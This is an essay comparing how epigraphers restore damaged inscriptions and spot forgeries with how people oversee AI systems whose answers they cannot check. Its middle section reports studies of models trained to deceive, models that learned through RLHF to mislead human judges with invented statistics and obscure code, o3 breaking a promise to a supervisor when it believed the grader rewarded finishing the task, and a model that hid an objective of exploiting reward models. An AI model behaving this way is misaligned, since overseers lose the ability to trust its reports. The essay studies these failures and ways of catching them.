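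Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then restored most of the lost accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, even though the expert model used to compute those scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. This worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In another test, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

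These are impressive results for a method without an answer key, but the conditions suited it. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if the models have the same background beliefs, and approximately stable if the group is large and varied enough. Their proof covers a model that deceives alone but not several that collude. Restoration models could undermine the method without colluding. If most of them had learned the same mistaken restoration from one edition, repeating it would predict the others' answers very well.

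### Labels that fit together

A model may contain information that people don't know how to ask for. If human labels are unreliable, researchers can instead look for a set of labels that fit together well.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses cross-checking in place of an answer key. In the version for large datasets, a model first labels every example, for instance by marking each proposed solution to a problem as right or wrong. The algorithm then fixes contradictions, such as two different solutions both marked as right. Next it divides the examples into groups and, for each group in turn, trains the model on the other groups and has it relabel that one. It then fixes any new contradictions, trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process. The algorithm keeps labels that the model can predict from the others.

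According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several others, including debate, have matched the performance of models trained on correct labels. The paper's mathematical explanation is that many rules can fit a small number of trusted labels, and choosing the rule that is simplest under the pretrained model helps avoid those that fit by accident. But the pretrained model learned its measure of simplicity from texts that people wrote, so a widely repeated mistake may also count as simple.

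In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested methods for finding knowledge inside a model. When they added a fictional character's opinion to each example, the methods often picked out her opinion instead of the right answer, because it was just as consistent. A model could likewise learn to label restorations by whether a standard edition would print them. Because one editor's preferences are often more regular than the truth, those labels would be highly consistent with one another.

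### When every model makes the same mistake

All these methods become weaker when models make the same mistakes, and models often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An editor who found so many shared errors in two manuscripts would conclude that they had a common source.

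A majority vote among models doesn't reliably find the right answer. In the test on Colombian law, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often missed it. Some of the loss may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

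Restoration models are especially likely to share mistakes because they learn from the same editions, some of which contain wrong restorations. Suppose every model had learned "starting unjust blows" from Stroud's text of Draco's law. A consistency check would find no contradiction, peer prediction would reward the phrase because the other models would give it too, and a search for coherent labels could well mark it as correct. These three methods detect only inconsistency. A critic or debater could still expose the error by pointing the judge to Pitt's photographs or to the speeches about assault. This evidence would show that the restoration lacks support, but not what the stone originally said.

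Researchers can at least measure how often restoration models share mistakes on hidden text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests a suitable measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two models fill the same 60 of 100 gaps correctly and give the same wrong word in ten more. The measure is then 10/40, or 25 per cent. When the models agree, they are right 60 times out of 70, or about 86 per cent of the time. This accuracy could be lower on real gaps, since editors' guesses may have more influence there than on formulas that survive intact.

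Shared mistakes also make models unreliable judges of each other. Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers as the key, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had erred. The trial on IG II² 116 had the same weakness, with editors in place of the judging model.

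*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes that models rank a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes their own. Even with the names hidden, a model could still favour its own answer because it contains the words the model finds most probable. Ding cites earlier studies in which models acting as judges favoured their own output. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models it had tested on tasks from its own work preferred their own output to better human work. If a model did the same with restorations, it would reject an editor's conjecture when that conjecture was better than its own.

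## When the system has been trained to please its judge

Epigraphers have one advantage over most people who supervise AI systems, which is that the broken stones they study haven't been adjusted to convince them. Neither have models built only for restoration, such as Ithaca and Logion, which learned only to match hidden text. Most chatbots go through a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their choices. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

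The main objection to drawing lessons from epigraphy is that editors are used to proposals that are simply wrong, whereas a chatbot's wrong answers may come from a process that selected them for being believable.

### What the reward pays for

Suppose a model gets a share *r* of its answers right, and its judge approves a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones. If each approval earns one point, the model's average reward is

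reward = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

If a model is right half the time, and its judge approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy to 60 per cent would add 0.06 to its reward. It would gain just as much, with no change in accuracy, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that the judge approved 32 per cent of them. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, greater accuracy doesn't increase the model's reward, and only making its answers look better does.

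Training reinforces whatever won approval, so this can happen without any intention to deceive. The formula does not show that training will produce more convincing mistakes, because that depends on whether such mistakes are easier to learn than right answers.

### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

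For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
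|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. After the first kind of training, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the reading answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

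The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. In one answer to a reading question, the model invented economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs also became harder to read, which forced the students to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test that the student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's attempt.

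When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem is therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Developers can often reward correctness in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but nobody can reward it directly for lost text.

The models were small and are now old, and an editor has much more than three minutes. The extra time would expose an invented statistic, but it would help much less in choosing between "generals" and "prytaneis" at Erythrae.

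### Siding with the grader

A more recent paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examines whether training had taught a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3, to aim at a high score or at what its developers intended. Answers alone can't show this, because both aims lead to the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs that put the two aims in conflict.

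Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy in each pair learned from these that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish their task.

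The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So what it had learned about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 later.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, its behaviour changed much less. But on two of the four main tests, the tendency grew clearly in some comparisons and not in others.

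The effect also varied between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that let them earn rewards by tampering with the tests of their code. In one of the style tests, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the released model had safety training that these versions lacked. The grader in the invented documents was also a program that scores code, not a person reading an argument, so the study doesn't show that o3 learned to persuade people. It does show that training can make a model's honesty depend more on what it has learned about its judge, which is a problem when nobody can check the model's answers.

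Persuasive models helped judges reach the truth in the debates described earlier, but in those debates an opponent could point to the text.

### Texts made to satisfy experts

Scholars have long faced texts made to win their approval. The *Corpus Inscriptionum Latinarum*, the standard collection of Latin inscriptions, prints forged and suspect ones in separate sections and marks their numbers with an asterisk. Calvelli (2019), in *Lineamenti per una storia della critica della falsificazione epigrafica*, traces how its editors decided which inscriptions belonged in those sections.

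In 1847 Theodor Mommsen, the German historian who directed the project, distinguished three sources of forgeries. Dealers carved new stones or added inscriptions to ancient urns. Local writers invented inscriptions, usually on paper, to glorify their home towns. Professional forgers such as Pirro Ligorio, a sixteenth-century antiquarian, invented inscriptions in large numbers and gave them false places of discovery. Mommsen thought the professionals' forgeries were the hardest to detect.

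Mommsen had already spent seven years on the inscriptions of the Kingdom of Naples, and he wrote that checking each text for suspicious language would have taken more than another seven. He judged the people who had reported the inscriptions instead. He presumed them honest, but once he had proved that one of them had committed fraud, he moved almost everything known only from that person to the suspect section.

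The sixteenth-century Spanish scholar Antonio Agustín had reasoned similarly. He doubted one inscription because its language and spelling didn't suit Cato's time, and because the report came from known liars, whom he wouldn't believe even when they told the truth.

Mommsen also arranged inscriptions by place. Earlier collections had grouped them by type, which made it easy to forget where each was supposed to have come from. Once a collection listed everything reported from a town, a scholar could go there and ask whether each stone had ever existed.

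Judging the source was sensible because a skilled forger can imitate the signs of authenticity. In *Mariangelo Accursio and Pirro Ligorio*, Gregori and Papini discuss misspellings that Ligorio may have added to his forgeries to imitate uneducated stonecutters. An odd spelling normally makes a text look more authentic, much as a difficult reading in a manuscript is often the original one.

The rule also condemned some genuine inscriptions, because a forger may copy real stones too. Scholars have since rescued some of these from among Ligorio's inventions. Mommsen expected this, and told a colleague that the suspect section should serve as purgatory as well as hell. Calvelli thinks scholars should now reassess the condemned texts case by case. Current Epigraphy's *research project on epigraphic forgeries* (2016) announced a project, led by Calvelli, to build an open database of forgeries.

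### The "Gospel of Jesus' Wife"

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard Divinity School, presented a scrap of papyrus with eight broken lines of Coptic, the language of Christian Egypt. One line contained the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife ...'" King dated the papyrus to the fourth century and thought the text might go back to a second-century Greek gospel.

Experts disagreed from the start. Two specialists who examined the papyrus for King thought it was probably genuine. Bernhard (2015), in *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, notes that two of the three anonymous reviewers of King's article were critical, but that a leading Coptic linguist then told her there was no grammatical reason to condemn the papyrus. All of them judged whether an ancient writer could have produced such a text.

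Other scholars made faster progress by asking where the words had come from. Within three days of King's announcement, Francis Watson argued that someone had assembled them from the *Gospel of Thomas*, a collection of sayings of Jesus that survives in a single Coptic manuscript. Less than a week later, Bernhard suggested that the forger had used Michael Grondin's online edition, which gave an English translation under each Coptic word.

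The best clue was a typing error in Grondin's 2002 PDF, which left out a letter that marks "life" as the object of the verb in one saying. The manuscript and Grondin's other versions have the letter, but the first line of the papyrus, "my mother gave me life", lacks it too. King found four fourth-century examples of a similar omission, so the missing letter alone could be a coincidence. But Bernhard identified at least five suspicious features, and argued in a blog post that the owner's English translation of the papyrus also depended on Grondin's.

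The first laboratory tests couldn't establish that the text was genuine, though they initially seemed to support those who thought it was. Radiocarbon dating put the papyrus between AD 659 and 869, and the ink was carbon-based, like many ancient inks. These results ruled out King's fourth-century date but not an ancient or medieval text. They didn't rule out forgery either, because a forger can buy blank old papyrus and mix carbon ink to an ancient recipe. Later tests found that the ink resembled modern inks, but by then most scholars had rejected the papyrus.

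The radiocarbon dates counted more heavily against the authenticity of the "Jesus' Wife" fragment when combined with other evidence. Christian Askeland studied a fragment of John's Gospel from the same owner and found that it had been copied from a manuscript first published in 1924. The dialect of the John fragment had died out by the sixth century, but its papyrus dated from the seventh or eighth. According to the Church Times, its ink, handwriting and pen matched those of the "Jesus' Wife" fragment.

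The full story of the papyrus's ownership emerged only in 2016, when the journalist Ariel Sabar traced it to a former Egyptology student, who denied forging it. Sabar also showed that a letter supporting the papyrus's history was probably fake. King then conceded that the evidence pointed towards forgery. The provenance confirmed what the copying had already shown, but if King had investigated the provenance first, she might never have announced the find.

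Close parallels normally support a restoration, but in this case they were so close that they looked like the forger's source. A defender could reply that early Christian writers often borrowed from each other. Watson answered that a gospel writer who reuses another gospel usually tells the same story in different words, whereas the papyrus uses the same words to make a different conversation.

### Where did the answer come from?

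A text's plausibility is weaker evidence that it is genuine when someone wrote it to persuade. In the earlier example, the judge approved 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so an approved answer had an 80 per cent chance of being right. If training raises approval of wrong answers to 80 per cent too, an approved answer is right only half the time, as often as a rejected one. The judge then needs evidence about how the system produced the answer.

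Anyone overseeing such a system should first find out what its training rewarded. This now matters for restorations too. When a historian queries Ithaca or Aeneas through Gemini, the suggested word may come from a model that learned only to predict text, while the fluent commentary comes from a chatbot. She should judge the two separately and not become more confident in the word because the commentary is well written.

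She can also check the record of how the system worked, if it keeps one. Suppose it cites three decrees in favour of "generals". The record might show that it searched for decrees proposed by either board, or that it chose "generals" first and then searched only for decrees that supported that choice. She could find an invented decree by looking up all three, but only the record could show her that the system had ignored decrees proposed by prytaneis.

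A simple version of the o3 experiment needs no answer key. A historian could ask about the Erythrae decree in two separate conversations, mentioning in one that she favours "generals" and in the other that she favours "prytaneis". If the answer follows her preference both times, it is worthless as evidence about the stone. She learns less if the answer stays the same, because a capable model may recognise the test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the prompt.

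Mommsen's rule would need some adjustment, because chatbots invent references often enough that rejecting everything from any model that had ever done so might leave nothing to use. A reasonable version would be that once a model has invented a parallel, an editor accepts only the claims from it that she has checked herself. Like Mommsen's rule, this would sometimes discard true statements.

Developers and outside auditors can look at the model itself, with mixed success so far. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

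Access to the training data may help more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all discovered what it was doing. The fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model.

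## Deciding what to print and how to mark the doubt

After weighing a conjecture, an editor has to decide whether to print it in the text, mention it only in the notes, or leave a gap. A false restoration in the text may mislead historians who never look at the stone, while leaving out a true one withholds a reading they could have used.

### When to print a guess

Suppose that printing a wrong restoration does five times as much harm as omitting a right one. If the restoration has a probability *p* of being right, printing it has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*) and omitting it has an expected cost of *p*. Printing is better when

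5(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 5/6

which is about 83 per cent. If a wrong restoration does *c* times as much harm, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*).

In a translation for students, where a gap mainly interrupts the sentence, printing a wrong word might be as bad as leaving out a right one, so the editor would print any word more likely right than wrong. If the missing word is a name that historians would use to date a war, she might think printing a wrong one 20 times worse than leaving out the right one, and want to be 95 per cent sure. An editor who was 70 per cent sure that the missing word at Erythrae was "generals" would print it for the students but not for the historians.

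The editor should apply the rule to a whole restoration, not word by word. If five words each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, and those chances are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent.

The same rule works for AI models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model before each question that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The model should then answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A five-point penalty again makes the threshold 5/6. Most tests have no such penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scored best by always guessing. Restoration tests that count only exact matches also reward guessing.

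A model that isn't given a confidence threshold for answering may use a very low one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was 38.6 per cent. That threshold would suit a user who thought a mistake did only about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good. When the researchers gave Gemma a threshold, it followed the instruction imperfectly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow whatever threshold the user states, but the method was developed mainly on questions with checkable answers.

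An editor rarely knows *p* precisely. The rule still helps, because two editors who disagree about printing a word can use it to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about the harm a mistake would do.

### Why editors disagree

Dow describes two extremes. Johannes Kirchner, who edited many of the inscriptions of Athens, tried to print only restorations he was certain of. Benjamin Meritt also printed restorations that he didn't claim were right word for word. He argued that a continuous text makes the editor's interpretation easier to follow and proves that the interpretation fits the space, and that the brackets around restored text protect the reader. Meritt's colleague Malcolm McGregor asked doubters for "an intelligent tolerance", though he admitted that epigraphers were at fault when they built detailed history on tentative restorations.

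Dow thought Meritt's practice left too much work to the reader. Meritt had read the end of a man's name as "-khimenes", and another scholar completed it in an index as "Erkhimenes". Dow could not find that name in the reference books. He then looked at a squeeze, a cast of the stone's surface, and saw that the letters were "-kimenes". The right restoration was Alkimenes, a well-attested name. Few readers would go to that trouble, and some reject restorations altogether. Dow mentions a historian who accepted "only what is on the stone" in Meritt and his colleagues' edition of the Athenian tribute lists, and so rejected the safe restorations along with the doubtful ones.

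Kirchner's strictness has drawbacks too. If every uncertain restoration goes in the commentary, the commentary can end up containing a second text, which students then pencil into the first. Dow himself had also restored texts freely. He once restored 14 whole lines of a decree to work out the height of the slab, and a reviewer who missed that purpose objected. Later finds showed that the restoration was two lines too long.

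Dow's most useful distinction is between restoring a formula and restoring a fact. If an editor completes a standard phrase where the mason cut something unusual, the mistake does little harm. But in the tribute list for 443/2 BC, Meritt and his colleagues restored 18 lines of cities and payments based on other years, although no letter or numeral of those lines survives. The cities probably paid, but drought or local unrest could have reduced any of the amounts. Even if both kinds of restoration were equally likely to be right, an editor would have reason to print the formula and keep the payments in the notes.

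### One line with all the signs

Most editors of inscriptions and papyri now use the Leiden conventions, named after the Dutch city where papyrologists adopted them in the early 1930s. Here is a line from an invented decree, in English, as an editor might print it:

> [The cou]ncil resolṿẹd to praise Nik[....] son of [- - -] bec⟨a⟩use he {he} sent †tolbes† to the city

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
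| [The cou] | Lost letters that the editor has restored |
| ṿẹ | Damaged letters whose surviving strokes would not identify them on their own |
| [....] | Four lost letters that the editor has not restored |
| [- - -] | An unknown number of lost letters |
| ⟨a⟩ | A letter that the mason left out or got wrong, supplied by the editor |
| {he} | Letters that the mason cut by mistake and the reader should ignore |
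| †tolbes† | Legible text that the editor thinks is corrupt and cannot correct |

For longer gaps, editors often print a number instead of a row of dots. The University of Waterloo's *Greek Epigraphy* gives […12…] as an example. The daggers come from editions of texts that survive in manuscripts. If the letters on a stone are clear but make no sense, Dow would print them in capitals, so this word would be TOLBES.

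Readers still have to check which system an edition uses. Dow points out that angle brackets in Greek epigraphy once marked letters to be deleted, but since about 1932 have usually meant the opposite. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online collection, uses them only for letters the mason left out and has a separate sign for corrections.

### What the brackets don't show

Dow's main complaint was that scholars had never agreed on what square brackets around a restoration mean. Some editors meant that the words had certainly been on the stone, while others meant only that they might have been.

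In the invented line, hardly anyone would dispute "[The cou]ncil". If the editor then fills the next gap with "Nik[anor]", the brackets look the same as those around the safe restoration, even though "Nik[aios]" would fit just as well. Mahoney, in *Electronic Textual Editing*, also criticizes the Leiden signs for having no way to show how confident the editor is.

Dow wrote that with dots, "theory is clear, practice often delinquent". Mahoney gives the example of a damaged triangular letter between a nu and a xi, which must be an alpha because the sequence needs a vowel. Dow's rule is to judge each letter in isolation, so this alpha requires a dot, but some editors leave it out. A letter without a dot may therefore be clear in itself, or the editor may have inferred it from the letters around it.

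Dow proposed marking doubtful restorations with a small question mark inside the brackets. Restorations that were certain would have no question mark, probable ones would appear as in "Nik[anor?]", and anything weaker would normally go in the commentary. If a whole text was conjectural, the editor could put the warning in a heading instead. Dow expected some editors to object that question marks would spoil the page, and replied that such editors preferred "probable deception of many readers to typographical infelicity".

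Adding a question mark to the earlier calculation as a middle option shows when it is useful. Suppose, as before, that printing a wrong restoration plainly does 5 units of harm and omitting a right one does 1. Suppose also that a restoration with a question mark does 1.5 units of harm if wrong, because some readers ignore the mark, and 0.25 if right, because some readers distrust it unnecessarily. The editor should then print the word plainly if the chance that it is right is above about 93 per cent, print it with a question mark between 67 and 93 per cent, and leave it out of the text below that. If every reader ignored the question mark, using it would be no better than printing the word plainly.

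Digital editions can record the same distinction. EpiDoc is a standard for encoding inscriptions in XML, a format in which labels tell a computer what each piece of text is. Tupman (2026), in *Editorial restoration*, a page of the EpiDoc guidelines, gives the example of a name that begins "Bon" and that an editor has tentatively completed as Bonifatius. The code is

`Bon<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">ifatius</supplied>`

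and a program can display it as Bon[ifatius?]. Without `cert="low"`, the restoration would appear in plain brackets.

Mahoney reports that the EpiDoc community considered expressing certainty as a percentage but decided this was too complicated. It chose to mark readings only as certain or uncertain and leave the details to the commentary. Other projects use more grades. UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, for example, tells transcribers to mark their certainty as low, medium or high.

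EpiDoc is based on a more general standard from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), which does allow numbers. TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* explains how to give rival interpretations their own probabilities and how to make one interpretation depend on another. In its example, "Essex" appears twice and could mean either the county or the earl. An encoder can record a 60 per cent chance that the first "Essex" is the county, and add that the second must mean the same as the first.

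Such links would be more useful to epigraphers than precise percentages, since few editors could say whether they were 80 or 85 per cent sure. In the fragmentary decree, the line length of 26 letters was worked out from a few restorations, and an editor could record that every restoration later fitted to that length depends on those few. If somebody disproved one of the few, a program could list all the dependent restorations that needed another look.

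### The notes under the text

The critical apparatus records readings that the editor considered and did not print. EpiDoc's *Apparatus criticus* explains that editors of literature use it mainly for differences between manuscripts. An inscription normally survives in one copy, so its apparatus lists what earlier editors read, along with other possible restorations and corrections. An entry for the invented line might be

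> 1 Nik[anor] Keller, comparing a list of envoys; Nik[aios] Rossi; gap left by Adler

The number refers to the line. The entry names who proposed each restoration and briefly gives Keller's reason. It also shows that Adler found neither restoration good enough to print. Longer arguments go in the commentary.

An entry like this can save a historian from an old mistake. Bodard gives an example from a papyrus in which line 23 now refers to "the aforementioned" woman. The apparatus preserves the first editor's reading, ὡ[ς (ἐτῶν) ιϛ], "about 16 years old". The brackets show that the first editor saw only the first letter and restored the rest, including the woman's age. A historian who remembers her age from the old edition can learn from the note why the new one omits it.

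Battezzato observes in *The End of Philology* that philologists often present conjectures as true, certain and final. The apparatus is also a useful corrective to this habit, because it lists rejected conjectures that scholars once argued for too.

### Recording a machine's conjecture

Guidance on recording AI conjectures is still developing. The organisers of the AI4AS conference planned to draft guidelines at the 2026 meeting for the responsible use of AI on ancient languages, and to publish them afterwards. The Digital Orientalist's *Syriac AI Manuscripts and Fragments* (2025) calls for clear labels on AI-generated images of manuscripts, partly because forgers could use the same technology.

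The most detailed proposal concerns scanned papyrus rolls like those from Herculaneum. *Scholarly Editing and AI* (Brusuelas, 2021) suggested that an edition identify the scan, the section of papyrus and the version of the AI model for each passage. Brusuelas also considered naming the model and the editor in the apparatus, but assumed the usual abbreviation for the papyrus would be enough for now. A conjecture needs a fuller record than a detected letter, because a better scan can correct a letter but can't recover text on a missing piece.

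For the gap at Erythrae, the record might look like this, with invented percentages:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Ithaca, 2022 version, queried on 3 December 2026 |
| Text supplied | Nine blanks, with earlier editors' restorations removed |
| Suggestions | "Generals" 48%, "prytaneis" 31%, full list saved |
| Editor's view beforehand | Undecided, since both boards proposed decrees at Erythrae |
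| Editor's view afterwards | Undecided |
| Decision | Gap in the text, both words in the apparatus |
| Responsible | The editor, by name |

The exact input matters because a restoration left in the surrounding text could give the model a clue that isn't on the stone. Developers also replace their models, so the saved list may be the only record of what the old version suggested. If the editor favoured "prytaneis" beforehand and then switched to "generals", a reader would want to know what reason she had besides the percentage.

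A person should answer for the decision, even if the model suggested the word first. TEI already lets editors name the person responsible for each part of the text. A reviewer can ask that person to defend or withdraw the reading. The reviewer could question a chatbot too, but its explanation might have little to do with how it produced the suggestion.

Editors should also take care in crediting the model. An apparatus entry of "generals Wilamowitz, Ithaca" would look like independent agreement, although Ithaca may have learned the word from an edition that printed Wilamowitz's suggestion. A better entry would credit the word to Wilamowitz, add that Ithaca ranked it first, and note whether Ithaca's training texts included the decree.

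Nobody will keep such a record for every missing letter, but it would be reasonable to require one when the model supplied the printed reading or changed the editor's mind. A general statement in the introduction could cover routine formulas.

### The same distinctions in an ordinary AI report

An AI system's report often presents evidence and guesses in the same confident prose, much like an inscription printed without brackets. Most readers wouldn't know the Leiden signs, but labels in plain words could do the same job. Here are the labels for the invented decree, and for a report on why a company's website went down:

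| Label | In the decree | In the website report |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "-ncil" and "to praise Nik-" | The log records a disk error at 02:14 |
| Observed but unclear | The "v" and "e" of "resolved" | A cut-off entry seems to name the backup program |
| Inferred | "The cou-", from the usual formula | The disk was full, because later attempts to save files failed |
| Guessed | Nikanor, though Nikaios also fits | The backup program filled the disk, though a faulty update could have done so |
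| Missing | The name of Nik-'s father | No log survives for 01:50 to 02:10 |
| Changed | Added "a" and removed the second "he" | Moved all times forward an hour because the clock was slow |
| Not understood | "tolbes" | An error code that is not in the manual |

Without the labels, the report might read, "The backup program filled the disk and brought down the website at 02:14." That sentence combines an observation, an inference and a guess, and a manager who read it might replace the backup program unnecessarily.

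Anything labelled an observation should link to the original record, because a chatbot may invent it. Each inference should come with a reason, and each guess with the most likely alternative. Dow's rule for dots applies here too, so if the cut-off entry shows only the letters "ba", the report should give those two letters and not the name that would best fit the explanation.

### How readers respond to the marks

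These labels are useful only if people treat the doubtful claims differently. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

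None of the markings significantly improved accuracy. People who saw no marks were right 65.7 per cent of the time, and the other groups between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent. Shading words, the closest equivalent to an epigrapher's dots, made people agree with the AI more often (73.0 per cent of cases, compared with 67.4). Perhaps the unshaded words looked safer by contrast.

The scores for each step are more like the labels in the table, and they made people check less. Participants who saw them searched the web for 24.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 34.2 per cent in the group without marks. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9 per cent of the time) than when it was right (15.7 per cent), so they seem to have skipped mostly the searches they needed least. However, this didn't make their final answers more accurate.

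The marks may have been the problem. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select them for accuracy. The shading showed how predictable each word was, not whether the claim was true. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to reliable marks.

The wording of a hedge can change its effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also warns that people's reactions depend heavily on the phrasing.

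A warning can also make people distrust everything equally. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't make them more accurate. In another study it cites, showing people the AI's confidence didn't improve their decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Historians would have the same problem at Erythrae, where a low percentage would make them doubt "generals" without helping them choose "prytaneis". They would do best to leave the question open, but the participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study had to choose between two answers.

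*Referential Uncertainty* also reports that people's willingness to accept an AI system's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence. Readers of a restored inscription almost never find out whether the editor was right. Researchers could test editors' signs for doubt by hiding legible words in newly published texts and asking editors to restore them. Historians could then answer questions from versions with plain brackets, question marks or gaps, with "the evidence doesn't show" as a permitted answer. The results would show how often each version led historians to rely on a wrong restoration or ignore a right one.

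## How guesses turn into evidence, and how to stop it

A historian who relies on a wrong restoration may also pass it on. If she cites the restored word as a fact, the next editor can use it as a parallel to restore the same word on another stone, which then seems to confirm the first restoration. The historian Ernst Badian called this "history from square brackets" in 1989 and again in *Alexander and Philippi* (1993). The brackets around a restored word are easily lost when somebody quotes or translates the text, and the guess then looks like part of the original Greek.

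### King Alexander at Philippi

Badian objected to how historians used a marble inscription from Philippi, in northern Greece. It records how Alexander the Great settled a land dispute between the city and some Thracians who had moved in. Archaeologists found nine pieces in 1936, but the top four have been missing since the Second World War.

The opening lines mention envoys to Alexander. Part of the verb survives at the end of line 2 and part of Alexander's name in line 3, and editors filled the gap between them with "to King". The title matters because historians disagree about when the rulers of Macedon began to use *basileus*, "king", in official documents. In *The King and the Land in the Macedonian Kingdom*, the historian N. G. L. Hammond (1988) discussed the Philippi text together with an inscription from Kalindoia, another Macedonian town. He wrote that one of them "ends the long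 controversy" over the title.

Badian attacked the restoration a year later, and Hammond defended it in *Inscriptions concerning Philippi and Calindoea in the reign of Alexander the Great* (1990). As Badian quotes him, Hammond argued that the gap "has to be filled" by the word "to" and by a definition of Alexander, and that this made "to King" almost certain. Badian replied that "to" could just as well stand directly before Alexander's name, with a different word in front of it. For example, the envoys might have gone "jointly" to Alexander, or "gone up" to him. He compared Hammond's reasoning to a conjuror's forced card, which turns up because the conjuror has arranged it.

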